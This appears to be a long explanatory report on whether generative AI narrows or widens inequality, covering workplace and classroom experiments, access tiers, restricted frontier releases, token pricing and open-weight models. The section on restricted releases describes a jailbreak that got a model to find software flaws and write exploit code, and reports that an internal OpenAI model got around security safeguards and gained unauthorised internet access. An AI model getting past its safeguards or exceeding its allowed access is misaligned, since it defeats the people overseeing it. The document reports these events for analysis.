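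A general chatbot learned from a great deal of competent writing, so it can presumably help with a press release as the assistant helped with support calls, even though it has no access to one firm's best chats.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, so their study doesn't show who gets the money. A novice who performs like an experienced worker after two months may earn more. But the employer also has less reason to pay for experience, and could close the wage gap by paying experienced workers less.

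At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, AI help narrowed the gap between workers partly by making the best ones worse. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied staff who handle complaints and refunds by chat. Alibaba gave a random selection of them an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution at the start of each conversation. Using it raised the customer ratings of the weakest fifth by 2.1 points and lowered those of the best fifth by 1.5 points. When the best fifth used it, their customers were also more likely to come back with the same problem.

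Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that already worked well. Staff handle several chats at once, and after the assistant sped up the start of a chat, the best staff spent more time away in other chats, so customers waited longer for answers. The best staff can't have relied on the assistant too heavily, because they used it in only 18 percent of their chats, compared with 39 percent among the weakest fifth. Everybody in this experiment had the same tool, the weakest used it most, and the gap narrowed, but partly because the best staff served their customers less well.

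### Schooling, and who uses the tool

Everyone in these studies had already passed the same employer's hiring process or worked in a similar profession, so the gaps between them were small compared with those in the whole population. Cruces and colleagues studied the gap between people with more and less schooling. In late 2025 they gave 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Participants had to read several sources, work out the cause and write a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

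Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a college-level course scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those with less education. With AI, the gap shrank by about three-quarters, to 0.14. The less educated gained 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated 0.83. In the chat records, more educated people wrote more detailed requests and organised the work better, which may explain the remaining gap. All participants had a computer and belonged to online survey panels, so the experiment missed many of the people who would find AI hardest to use.

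This narrowing also depends on more and less educated people using AI at equal rates, because the experimenters decided who had the assistant. In the American survey of 2024, about 40 percent of graduates and 20 percent of other workers used AI at work. The table applies these rates to the Argentine scores. It sets the average score of less educated people without AI at zero and assumes that everyone who uses AI gains as much as people with the same schooling did in the experiment.

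| | More educated | Less educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Everybody uses AI | 1.38 | 1.24 | 0.14 |
| 40% of the more educated and 20% of the less educated use AI | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

In the last row, the gap between the education groups is wider than it would be without AI, even though less educated users gain more than more educated users. The gap among users is still only 0.14, but less educated users are 1.24 ahead of less educated non-users, more than twice the original gap between the education groups. With these gains, AI narrows the education gap only if the less educated use it at least two-thirds as much as the more educated. In the American survey, they used it half as much. The two-thirds threshold is only a rough guide, because the calculation combines data from two countries and rests on a single task.

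At the support company, the gap between workers with and without the assistant also grew, even as the weakest users were catching up with the strongest. Managers chose who got the assistant first, and those they chose were already solving more problems. Workers who got it solved 2.0 problems an hour before and 2.5 afterwards, while those who never got it solved 1.7, so the gap grew from 0.3 to 0.8. These are raw averages, not adjusted for differences in experience.

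Dell'Acqua and colleagues raise the same concern about workplaces that let individuals choose whether to use AI, where early users are more often men and people who are confident with technology. An employer that gives everyone the tool, as Alibaba did with the staff it selected, is more likely to see gaps narrow as they did in experiments.

### Advice that needs judgement

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) found that AI advice widened the gap between strong and weak performers among 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. Business advice, unlike a press release written by a chatbot, is worth nothing until someone decides whether to follow it. Half of the owners got an adviser built on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp, and the other half got a printed-style business guide,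 which hardly anyone used.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit over the next two months. But owners whose businesses had been performing above the median did about 15 percent better with it, and those below the median did about 8 percent worse. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent. The loss is more certain than the gain, since strong businesses vary enormously and their estimated gain is not quite distinguishable from zero.

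Weaker and stronger performers asked about the same things and received much the same advice, around two dozen suggestions each. Otis and colleagues found that weaker performers with the adviser were 12 percentage points more likely than similar owners without it to mention discounts or advertising when describing the changes they had made. Both lose money unless they bring in enough new customers. Stronger performers picked suggestions that fitted their own business. One found an alternative power source for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

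If this explanation is right, the complement that weaker owners lacked was the judgement to tell good advice from bad. They were not poorly schooled, as the median owner in the study had a college degree. But the explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of short written answers, and owners of stronger businesses may have had more money to try things properly.

Skilled people can also misjudge AI. The other half of the consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheet data suggested the wrong answer, and the consultants could find the right one only by reading some interviews carefully. Of those without GPT-4, 84 percent got it right, compared with 71 percent of those who used it and 60 percent of those who had also received a short training in how to use it. Graders who didn't know the right answer found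 GPT-4 users' recommendations more persuasive, even when they were wrong.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on different sides of it. Newer models can probably do the brand task, but the boundary moves with each model, so users have to keep working out where it is.

### Programmers and coding agents

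Programming has produced the most contradictory results. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of a programmer working with AI, reviews the earlier trials. In one trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, an assistant that suggests code raised output by 26 percent, mostly among junior staff. In early 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tested experienced maintainers of open-source software on problems in their own projects. The maintainers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster.

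Together, these results would narrow the gap between juniors and experts. But in a much larger study of more than 160,000 developers (Daniotti and colleagues, 2026, cited by Cruces and colleagues), experienced developers got most of the gains and early-career developers hardly any. That study observed people who chose to use AI, whereas the company trial assigned it at random. Juniors in a company also have seniors to check their code, which may matter as much as the tool.

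The METR result is also out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, its estimates pointed to a speed-up. Those estimates probably understate the benefit, because many developers did not want to do tasks without AI and left out the ones where they expected it to help most.

By 2026 many programmers had moved from assistants that suggest lines to agents that edit the files themselves while the programmer gives instructions and reviews the changes. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game based on noughts and crosses. One group used an agent. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write the code themselves.

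Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, whatever their skill at the start. In the chatbot group, more skilled students did better. A teacher or employer who looked only at the finished games therefore could not have picked out the stronger programmers in the agent group.

The students' understanding of their own code was much less equal. The agent group did much worse on questions about what parts of it did and what changing them would do, and in both groups students with more prior skill answered better. Students who pasted the task into the agent and accepted its edits automatically understood least. When everyone then had to extend the game without an agent, the agent group did slightly better, but only because they started from more complete code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. The study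 is small, and its comparison group also had some AI help, so it can't show how agents compare with working alone.

All these trials used models that are now far behind the best. The support company's assistant used GPT-3, and even the Argentine experiment and Balepur and colleagues' agent used GPT-4.1. Better models could widen or narrow the gap. Everyone gets about the same result when a model can do the whole job, as in the writing experiment, but a more powerful tool could make good judgement more valuable when users have to choose what is worth doing, as in Kenya. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which inequality can change direction as AI improves, depending on how strongly skill at one task correlates with skill at others.

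### AI tutors

Whether AI improves someone's work is a separate question from whether it teaches them anything, as it was for calculators. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues examined both in a study published in 2025, which followed nearly a thousand pupils in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. During practice sessions, some pupils used an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and others used a version that drew on material from their teachers to give hints without revealing the answer. The rest had only their books and notes.

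Practice grades rose by 48 percent with the ordinary chatbot and by 127 percent with the tutor version. On a later exam that all pupils took without help, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only books, while the tutor group did about as well as the book group. The calculator experiments found no comparable harm.

Which version a pupil gets matters for inequality. A free chatbot is closer to the ordinary version, but pupils whose parents or teachers make them try a problem first can use it as something like the tutor. Other pupils have to make themselves try first.

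The most encouraging trial in a poor country was a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, where teachers closely guided first-year senior secondary pupils as they practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4 (De Simone et al., 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, World Bank). The pupils' English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of pupils who had not got a place, a large effect for six weeks. Peru's laptops, which arrived with little training for teachers, had no such effect on school results.

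The Nigerian programme helped pupils at all levels of prior attainment, but girls and pupils who were already doing well gained most. It may therefore have narrowed the gap between girls and boys while widening the gap between stronger and weaker pupils. Because the comparison group had no extra lessons, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the chatbot rather than the additional hours with a teacher.

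Prior attainment does not always predict who gains. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject, some with a chatbot and some with ordinary materials. The chatbot improved results on average, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted how much a person gained. Skill at using AI, meaning the ability to ask good questions and check the answers, did predict it. People with little of this skill gained little, and some did worse than they would have without the chatbot. Giving people diagrams of how the subject's ideas fit together made the results more equal.

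The Argentine chat records suggest that skill at using AI partly follows schooling. If it also grows with practice, as Anthropic's data tentatively suggest, people who started early will have more of it. AI could still give some weak pupils a new chance, to the extent that skill at using it doesn't follow success at school.

AI can also help pupils by helping the adults who teach them. Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Tutor CoPilot, an assistant that suggests what a tutor could ask or explain next, with 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils from disadvantaged communities. Pupils whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and pupils of low-rated tutors were 9 points more likely. As in customer support, the assistant passed on what good practitioners do, and it most helped the pupils who would otherwise have had the weakest teaching.

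### Working without the tool

If AI improves weak performers' work only while they are using it, the old gap returns whenever the tool is unavailable. At the support company, the assistant sometimes went down for minutes or hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during these outages, workers who had used it for a few months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. They had probably learned by trying out its phrases and watching how customers reacted. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

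Other AI users have learned less or lost skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Those with an AI assistant weren't reliably faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Among those with the assistant, the ones who asked it to explain things scored higher than the ones who had it write the code.

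Experts can also lose skill. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI before it was introduced, and in 22 percent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed. If AI use caused the drop, it would narrow the gap between experts and novices by making experts worse, and more patients would have growths missed.

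In Argentina, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away right after the main task and asked everyone to explain the cause of the business problem and recall some details. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than less educated people who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations, so they had learned something about the problem. They still trailed the more educated AI users by 0.20 standard deviations. Heavy use of the assistant led to high scores on the main task even for people who put in little effort, but heavy users did well in the follow-up only if they had worked hard on the task.

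## Who can use the strongest AI models

In nearly all of these experiments, everyone in the AI group used the same system. Outside experiments, two people who both say they use AI may have very different tools. Ting made this point about phones, but it matters more for AI. The best models cost far more to run than the ones most people use, and companies and governments withhold some of them.

### Five layers of access

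A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In late 2026, a person's access to frontier models depends on which of five layers they are in.

| Layer | Who is in it | What they get | How they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Anyone with a connection, in a country the company serves | Weaker models, or a little time with stronger ones | Nothing, or by seeing advertisements |
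| Subscription | Individuals and firms on a paid plan | Strong public models, up to a usage limit | A flat monthly fee |
| Metered use | Mostly programmers and companies | Any public model, in any amount | By the token |
| Trusted access | Organisations the company has vetted | Models with fewer safeguards, or not yet on general sale | Usually by the token |
| Inside the company | The developer's own staff | Models nobody else has | Nothing |

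Companies meter AI use in tokens, which are pieces of text a few characters long. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words.

Most people are in the top row. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, so about 17 in 18 users paid nothing. Free Claude users don't get Anthropic's best public model, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists as included only in paid plans.

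Subscribers can also run out of usage. When Anthropic brought back an earlier version, Fable 5, in July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After that they had to buy credits, so their use of the model was metered again, with the effects on exploring that Donner described for mobile data.

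A person in a lower layer loses little when they want a letter drafted but a lot when they want to hand over a week's work. Anthropic recommends a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday tasks, and its published test results support the advice. On a test of whether code is good enough to add to a real project, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent. Graders comparing office work head to head slightly preferred Opus. But on the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects, Fable completed 41.3 percent and Opus completed 21.3 percent.

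Subscribers can use Fable 5.2, while vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, the restricted version. Both are the same model with different safeguards, and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the same price for both. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. Fable's users don't get help with hacking or with parts of biology and chemistry, where the model is good enough that criminals could use it for large cyberattacks or to build weapons. When Fable's safeguards flag a question on these subjects, an older and weaker Claude model usually answers it instead.

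The safeguards also catch harmless questions. Anthropic admits that many users have called them too broad, and has since loosened the ones for biology. Teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply to separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A hospital's research department can apply, but a student revising for a microbiology exam probably won't.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

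Anthropic began the year's run of restricted releases in early April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave only a handful of organisations access. It judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The model could break into software that people had believed secure. Whoever uses such a model first has an advantage, because defenders can repair the same flaws that attackers can exploit. Giving defenders access first lets them make repairs before attackers have a comparable tool.

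On 9 June, about two months after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* describes the two as identical except for the limits on what Fable's users can do. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. He was presumably counting from before the April announcement.

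Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. Such orders normally keep sensitive technology from leaving the country, but this one barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

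The government did not publish its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details, and that officials seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, got Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

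Anthropic objected that the weaknesses were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is a good response to the government's example but a weaker one to the risk, since a jailbreak that works on trivial flaws may also work on serious ones. Anthropic added that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked hacking help in general, though it said someone would probably find one eventually. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in the outcome, but the government never showed publicly that the jailbreak had led to any harm.

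Two weeks later, on 26 June, the Commerce Department restored some access to Mythos 5 by allowing Anthropic to supply it to "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). These were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI released its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to trusted partners and selected organisations before it reached the wider public.

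The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after its AI testing centre reviewed Fable's safeguards. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI model that screens requests, and it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable, but Mythos 5 came back only for selected American organisations.

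Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and likewise offered it first to selected cybersecurity defenders. The model was still in limited release on 9 November, the day Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale and reserved Mythos 5.2 for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic would slow down. The company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says that Anthropic "has paused" releases, but *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes the pause in the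 past tense, so it may already have ended, perhaps with the release of Fable 5.2. Anthropic continued to sell its existing models.

### Who loses from a restriction

When a company holds back a finished model, its staff can go on using it while customers wait, which widens the gap between them. If the company delays training instead, nobody gets the new model yet, and people who started late have longer to catch up. Anthropic did both in November, pushing back the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

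Anthropic also took a small step against the insiders' head start. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require more than 60 days. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had gone further in September, delaying training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

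Trusted access most clearly disadvantages those it excludes. A bank in Lagos runs much of the same software as a bank in New York, but in late June only American institutions could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in it. The Nigerian bank still benefited if an American user found a flaw in a shared program and the maker fixed it, much as Kerala's fishermen without phones gained from those who had them. But nobody with Mythos was checking the software the bank had written for itself. Attackers could also study a published fix to identify the flaw, then exploit it against anyone slow to install the fix.

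Other restrictions depend on who owns a company. Amodei said Anthropic had turned away firms controlled by the People's Republic of China, however much they were willing to pay.

The security case for the restriction could still be right. If Mythos can do what Anthropic says, releasing it to everyone at once would have exposed poorly defended organisations first, many of them in poor countries. The restriction probably protected these organisations even as it excluded them. But the argument from precedent relies on falling prices, and a lower price would not put a foreign bank on a list of American institutions.

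### Sixteen dollars a day

For people in the middle layers, money still decides how much AI they can use. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $40 per million output tokens, which it writes. Suppose someone runs an agent that reads a million new tokens a day and writes 200,000:

daily cost = 1 × $8 + 0.2 × $40 = $16

That is a moderate amount of work for an agent, which can easily read a million tokens while working through a large program or a few long reports. It also rereads the same material many times, but this adds little to the cost because Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million tokens for text that the system has recently processed and stored. The table compares the cost with average income, using rounded figures for GDP per head. It also includes a subscription at $20 a month, the price OpenAI set for its standard ChatGPT plan in 2023.

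| Country | Income per head, a year | Income per head, a day | Agent at $16 a day | Subscription at $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $86,000 | $236 | 7% of income | 0.3% of income |
| India | $2,500 | $6.85 | 2.3 times income | 10% of income |
| Mali | $1,000 | $2.74 | 5.8 times income | 24% of income |

GDP per head averages in children and people without jobs, so working adults earn more than these figures. People who would want a coding agent earn even more, so pay within a single occupation is a fairer comparison. New graduates at India's big IT service companies start on roughly $4,000 a year, or about $16 a working day. The median American software developer earns about $530 a working day.

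An employer in the United States who values a programmer's output at the programmer's salary would therefore gain from the agent if it raised output by more than about 3 percent. In India, the agent would have to double a new graduate's output. Indian firms that sell to American clients charge more for their programmers' work than they pay them, so their threshold is lower, but it is still many times the American one. Even if firms in both countries could buy the same model at the same price, it would make sense for the Indian firms to use it less. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries used newer technologies less intensively and could not say why, but low wages would be enough to explain it for AI agents.

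Choosing a cheaper model doesn't always save money. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2. But Franzen reports that on the coding test described earlier, Fable cost an average of $6.72 per task at one of its middle settings, while Opus cost $12.82 at its highest setting for almost the same score. Opus cost more because it used more tokens. Someone who cannot afford the better model may end up paying more for each finished job. Fable's highest setting cost $44.70 per task and scored worse than a cheaper setting, so knowing which setting to use can also save money.

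### Where the chips are

Every use of an AI model takes time on specialised chips, and most of those chips are in the United States and China. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that the two countries had 86 percent of the world's data-centre capacity. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch had recorded, and China about 15 percent. Those records covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and China's share is less certain because Chinese operators disclose less than American ones. Researchers at Oxford University counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI.

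This concentration limits access less than it would have with earlier networks. A village could not use a phone mast in another country, but a student in Bamako can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia with only a fraction of a second of added delay. Phones have also spread even though few countries make their own.

Concentration matters more for control. On 12 June one government's order to one company removed Fable 5 from every country where people used it, and no other government had any say. A country with its own chips could at least run a different model on them. Concentration also affects who waits when chips are scarce. Companies then tighten usage limits, and they have little reason to start with the customers who pay most.

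### Cheaper tokens and free plans

Three forces push the other way, and the most familiar is falling prices. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. Altman's figure of tenfold a year is near the bottom of that range. His example in *Three Observations* was a drop of about 150 times between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. GPT-4o was only four to six times cheaper, and the 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model. The example therefore overstates the fall, although the general trend is real.

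The price of the best model has fallen much less. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 at its release in March 2023. The agent's daily reading and writing would have cost $42 then, compared with $16 on Fable 5.2. That is a 2.6-fold fall in three years and eight months. At Altman's rate, a fixed level of AI should have become more than 4,000 times cheaper over the same period. Buyers now get a far better model for the money, but most people who could not afford the best model in 2023 still can't. People also use far more tokens, since a chatbot in 2023 replied with a few hundred words and an agent may now work for days.

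Anthropic's latest price cut, 20 percent in one version, is larger than most for a top model. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With Opus 5.5, at $4 and $20, the same reading and writing would cost $8 a day, which is still more than the average Indian's daily income.

Free plans do more for poor users than price cuts on the most expensive plans. A free user in Mali gets the same answers from a chatbot as a free user in Norway, and free users now have models that nobody could buy in 2023. Companies have also given away paid plans in countries where they want to grow. In late 2025 OpenAI offered Indians who signed up a free year of its cheapest paid plan. Reliance Jio, the operator whose free data had started India's price war, gave customers on its unlimited 5G plans 18 months of Google's paid AI plan.

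Such offers expire, and their sponsors expect many users to start paying. Jio's free data also ended after some months, but mobile data in India stayed cheap after the price war because customers could switch between operators. The same could happen with chatbots as long as several good ones compete.

Advertising is a less certain way to fund free use in poor countries. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. Advertisers pay to reach people who might buy something, so a user in Mali brings in a small fraction of what an American does, while each answer costs about as much to produce. Advertising does fund free search engines and social networks in poor countries, but their pages cost much less to produce than a long answer from a strong model. A company that depends on advertising may therefore give poorer users smaller models or lower usage limits,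 and might not tell them.

### Models anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone may download and run. Once someone has downloaded it, its maker can't raise the price, tighten the limits or switch it off. A clinic running one in June would have noticed no change on June 12.

The best open-weight models, which are now Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about three months on average, according to an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. Its 2024 study, which used a different method, put the lag at about a year. By comparison, low-income countries trail rich ones in internet use by more than 20 years. If the three-month figure is even roughly right, it is the best evidence for the egalitarian claim, because it concerns the quality of the tool and not just how many people have one.

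The estimate compares models on benchmark scores, which developers trying to catch up have good reason to concentrate on, so the lag in ordinary work may be longer. It also measures the lag from the date a closed model becomes public, leaving out any earlier period when only the company's staff or vetted organisations could use it. Restrictions on release can therefore shorten the measured lag without bringing open models any closer to the strongest closed ones.

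Running the model is also harder than downloading it. DeepSeek's V3 models have 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes of fast memory, while a cheap phone has a few gigabytes. A server that can hold them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Smaller models need much less memory. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single top gaming chip, which costs about $2,500, could run open models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. In India, $2,500 is a year's average income, so a school or small firm might be able to afford the chip, but most households could not.

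Most people therefore use open-weight models through companies that host them. Any host can offer the same model, so competition keeps the price close to the cost of running it. In late 2025 DeepSeek charged 28 cents per million input tokens and 42 cents per million output tokens for V3.2. At those prices, the agent's day of work would cost 36 cents, about 5 percent of the average daily income in India and 13 percent in Mali. Fable 5.2 would cost 44 times as much. At Altman's rate of decline, a 44-fold difference corresponds to a delay of about 20 months.

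That delay matters most to people who compete with users of Fable 5.2, such as programmers bidding for the same contracts. It also matters for security. People who download an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards, so if open models keep following a few months behind, hacking skills like those of Mythos will eventually reach people whom no company has vetted. Vetting then gives defenders a head start only as long as the delay. A government worried about this might try to stop companies from publishing such models, but that would also take away the cheapest strong AI available to people in poor countries.

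## Which features of the past cases AI shares

Free plans and downloadable models work much like the things that spread the mobile phone, but access limited to a list of vetted customers has no parallel in the history of the calculator. How well the past predicts AI therefore depends on the kind of AI. The table separates basic AI chat, which means asking a free or cheap chatbot questions, from frontier agents, which are frontier models that carry out long jobs with little supervision.

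| | Price path | Payment | Complements | Who paid for the poor | Does a better version matter? | Can a supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | Books became cheap early, but a child's time stayed expensive | Once, in childhood | A teacher and years of free time | Parents, churches, then the state | Yes, fluent reading is worth far more than a signature | No |
| Calculators | Fell about sixteenfold in four years; graphing models barely fell | Once | A battery and some arithmetic | Mostly the buyers; schools lent graphing models | Rarely, outside exams | No |
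| Internet | Fell in rich countries; a fixed line is still very expensive in poor ones | Monthly | Device, electricity, network, reading, search skills | Subsidies in some rich countries, little elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Smartphones | Fell to about $50, now rising | Handset once, data continuing | A signal and somewhere to charge | Mostly the users, who shared, prepaid and bought second-hand | Little for calls and payments, more for the internet | The service, but not the handset |
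| Basic AI chat | Free from the start, with limits | Nothing, or a monthly fee | A phone, a connection, some judgement | AI companies, hoping for later income | Little for everyday questions | Yes, but users can switch to a rival |
| Frontier agents | A given level gets cheaper fast, the best model slowly | By the token, or monthly up to a limit | A computer, valuable work, the ability to check results | Nobody yet | Yes | Yes |

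A resemblance between AI and an earlier technology predicts little by itself. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans recalls that many clever people expected Android phones to beat the iPhone because the open Windows PC had beaten the closed Mac. A shared feature tells us something about AI only if it helped or hindered the earlier technology. Low prices, for example, helped calculators spread much more than they helped books.

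### Basic chat and the smartphone

Basic chat has most in common with the smartphone. In both cases, much of the expensive equipment already existed, so companies could add poor customers cheaply, and they did so without waiting for governments to pay. Phone companies used prepayment and free incoming calls, and AI companies use free plans. The cheap version is also good enough for simple uses. An old Nokia sends money as well as a new iPhone does, and a free chatbot can draft a decent letter to a landlord.

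If the similarity holds, basic chat should spread quickly and then stall at the limits of mobile internet use. A chatbot usually needs a phone that can go online, and only about a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa use mobile internet. Services that answer by voice call or text message could reach people without it.

AI is less like prepaid mobile phones in who pays and in how much each new user helps the others. A prepaid customer covered the operator's costs from the first top-up, however small, and made the network more useful to other customers. A free chatbot user costs the company money with every question and does not directly benefit other users.

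### What frontier agents combine

Prepaid mobile data is metered, and internet providers can cut customers off. Frontier agents share both features, and the best version also keeps improving faster than people using older or cheaper versions can catch up. None of the four earlier technologies had all three features.

*AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (Rosalsky, 2026) compares the token with the unit on an electricity bill. The comparison fits how AI is billed, but a token's value depends on the model that produced it, while a kilowatt-hour is the same in every socket. The effective price firms paid for tokens fell by 41 percent between March and September 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), published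 in late October, also reports that prices had tumbled in recent months. If prices fell by 41 percent every six months, tokens would cost about a third as much after a year, a much smaller drop than Altman's tenfold. The two rates measure different things, since Altman tracks the price of a fixed level of AI, while the average price firms pay also depends on which models they choose.

Evans thinks a shortage of computing capacity has shaped recent prices, and that frontier models are following the same path as mobile data. Data traffic grew by several orders of magnitude in twenty years, yet the operators' share prices stayed flat and other companies captured the value. If that happens again, companies will probably replace metered pricing with bundles, and the payment column for agents will start to look like the one for smartphones. But Evans says nobody can know yet, because supply, demand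 and costs are all unstable.

AI access can be withdrawn from people who already have it, and this feature has the weakest parallel in the past cases. Southern legislatures could stop enslaved people from learning to read but could not take the skill from those who already had it, and Texas Instruments cannot switch off a calculator it sold in 1976. In June, one government's order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable worldwide for 19 days. Open-weight models are the main protection against such withdrawals, but Evans notes that China is reportedly considering regulating them and that export controls could expand.

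### Seven points behind, every year

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models that reason step by step before answering, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. As long as that trend lasts, someone whose model matches the best one from six months earlier stays about 7 points behind, and someone a year behind stays about 14 points behind.

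Gaps in access close because adoption cannot exceed 100 percent, so the leaders eventually run out of people to add. The index has no such maximum, so a follower can improve as fast as the leader without catching up.

The size of the gap also depends on how fast the leaders improve. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by only 6 points a year.

| Delay behind the best model | Gap at 6 points a year | Gap at 14 points a year |
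|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 3 | 7 |
| 1 year | 6 | 14 |
| 2 years | 12 | 28 |

The same six-month delay therefore puts someone more than twice as many points behind as it used to. At Altman's rate of price decline, someone with a hundredth of another person's budget is two years behind, or 28 points. That is about the gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If progress stopped, a follower a year behind would catch up within a year, and agents would become more like calculators, where a cheap one gives the same answer as an expensive one.

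The calculation assumes a constant delay, and the delay for open-weight models has been roughly constant. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of their average lag was three months, and its later estimate, for the period since January 2026, is four. The lag on hacking skills was 6 to 7 months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute had put it at 4 to 7, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag also looks longer on tests developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones.

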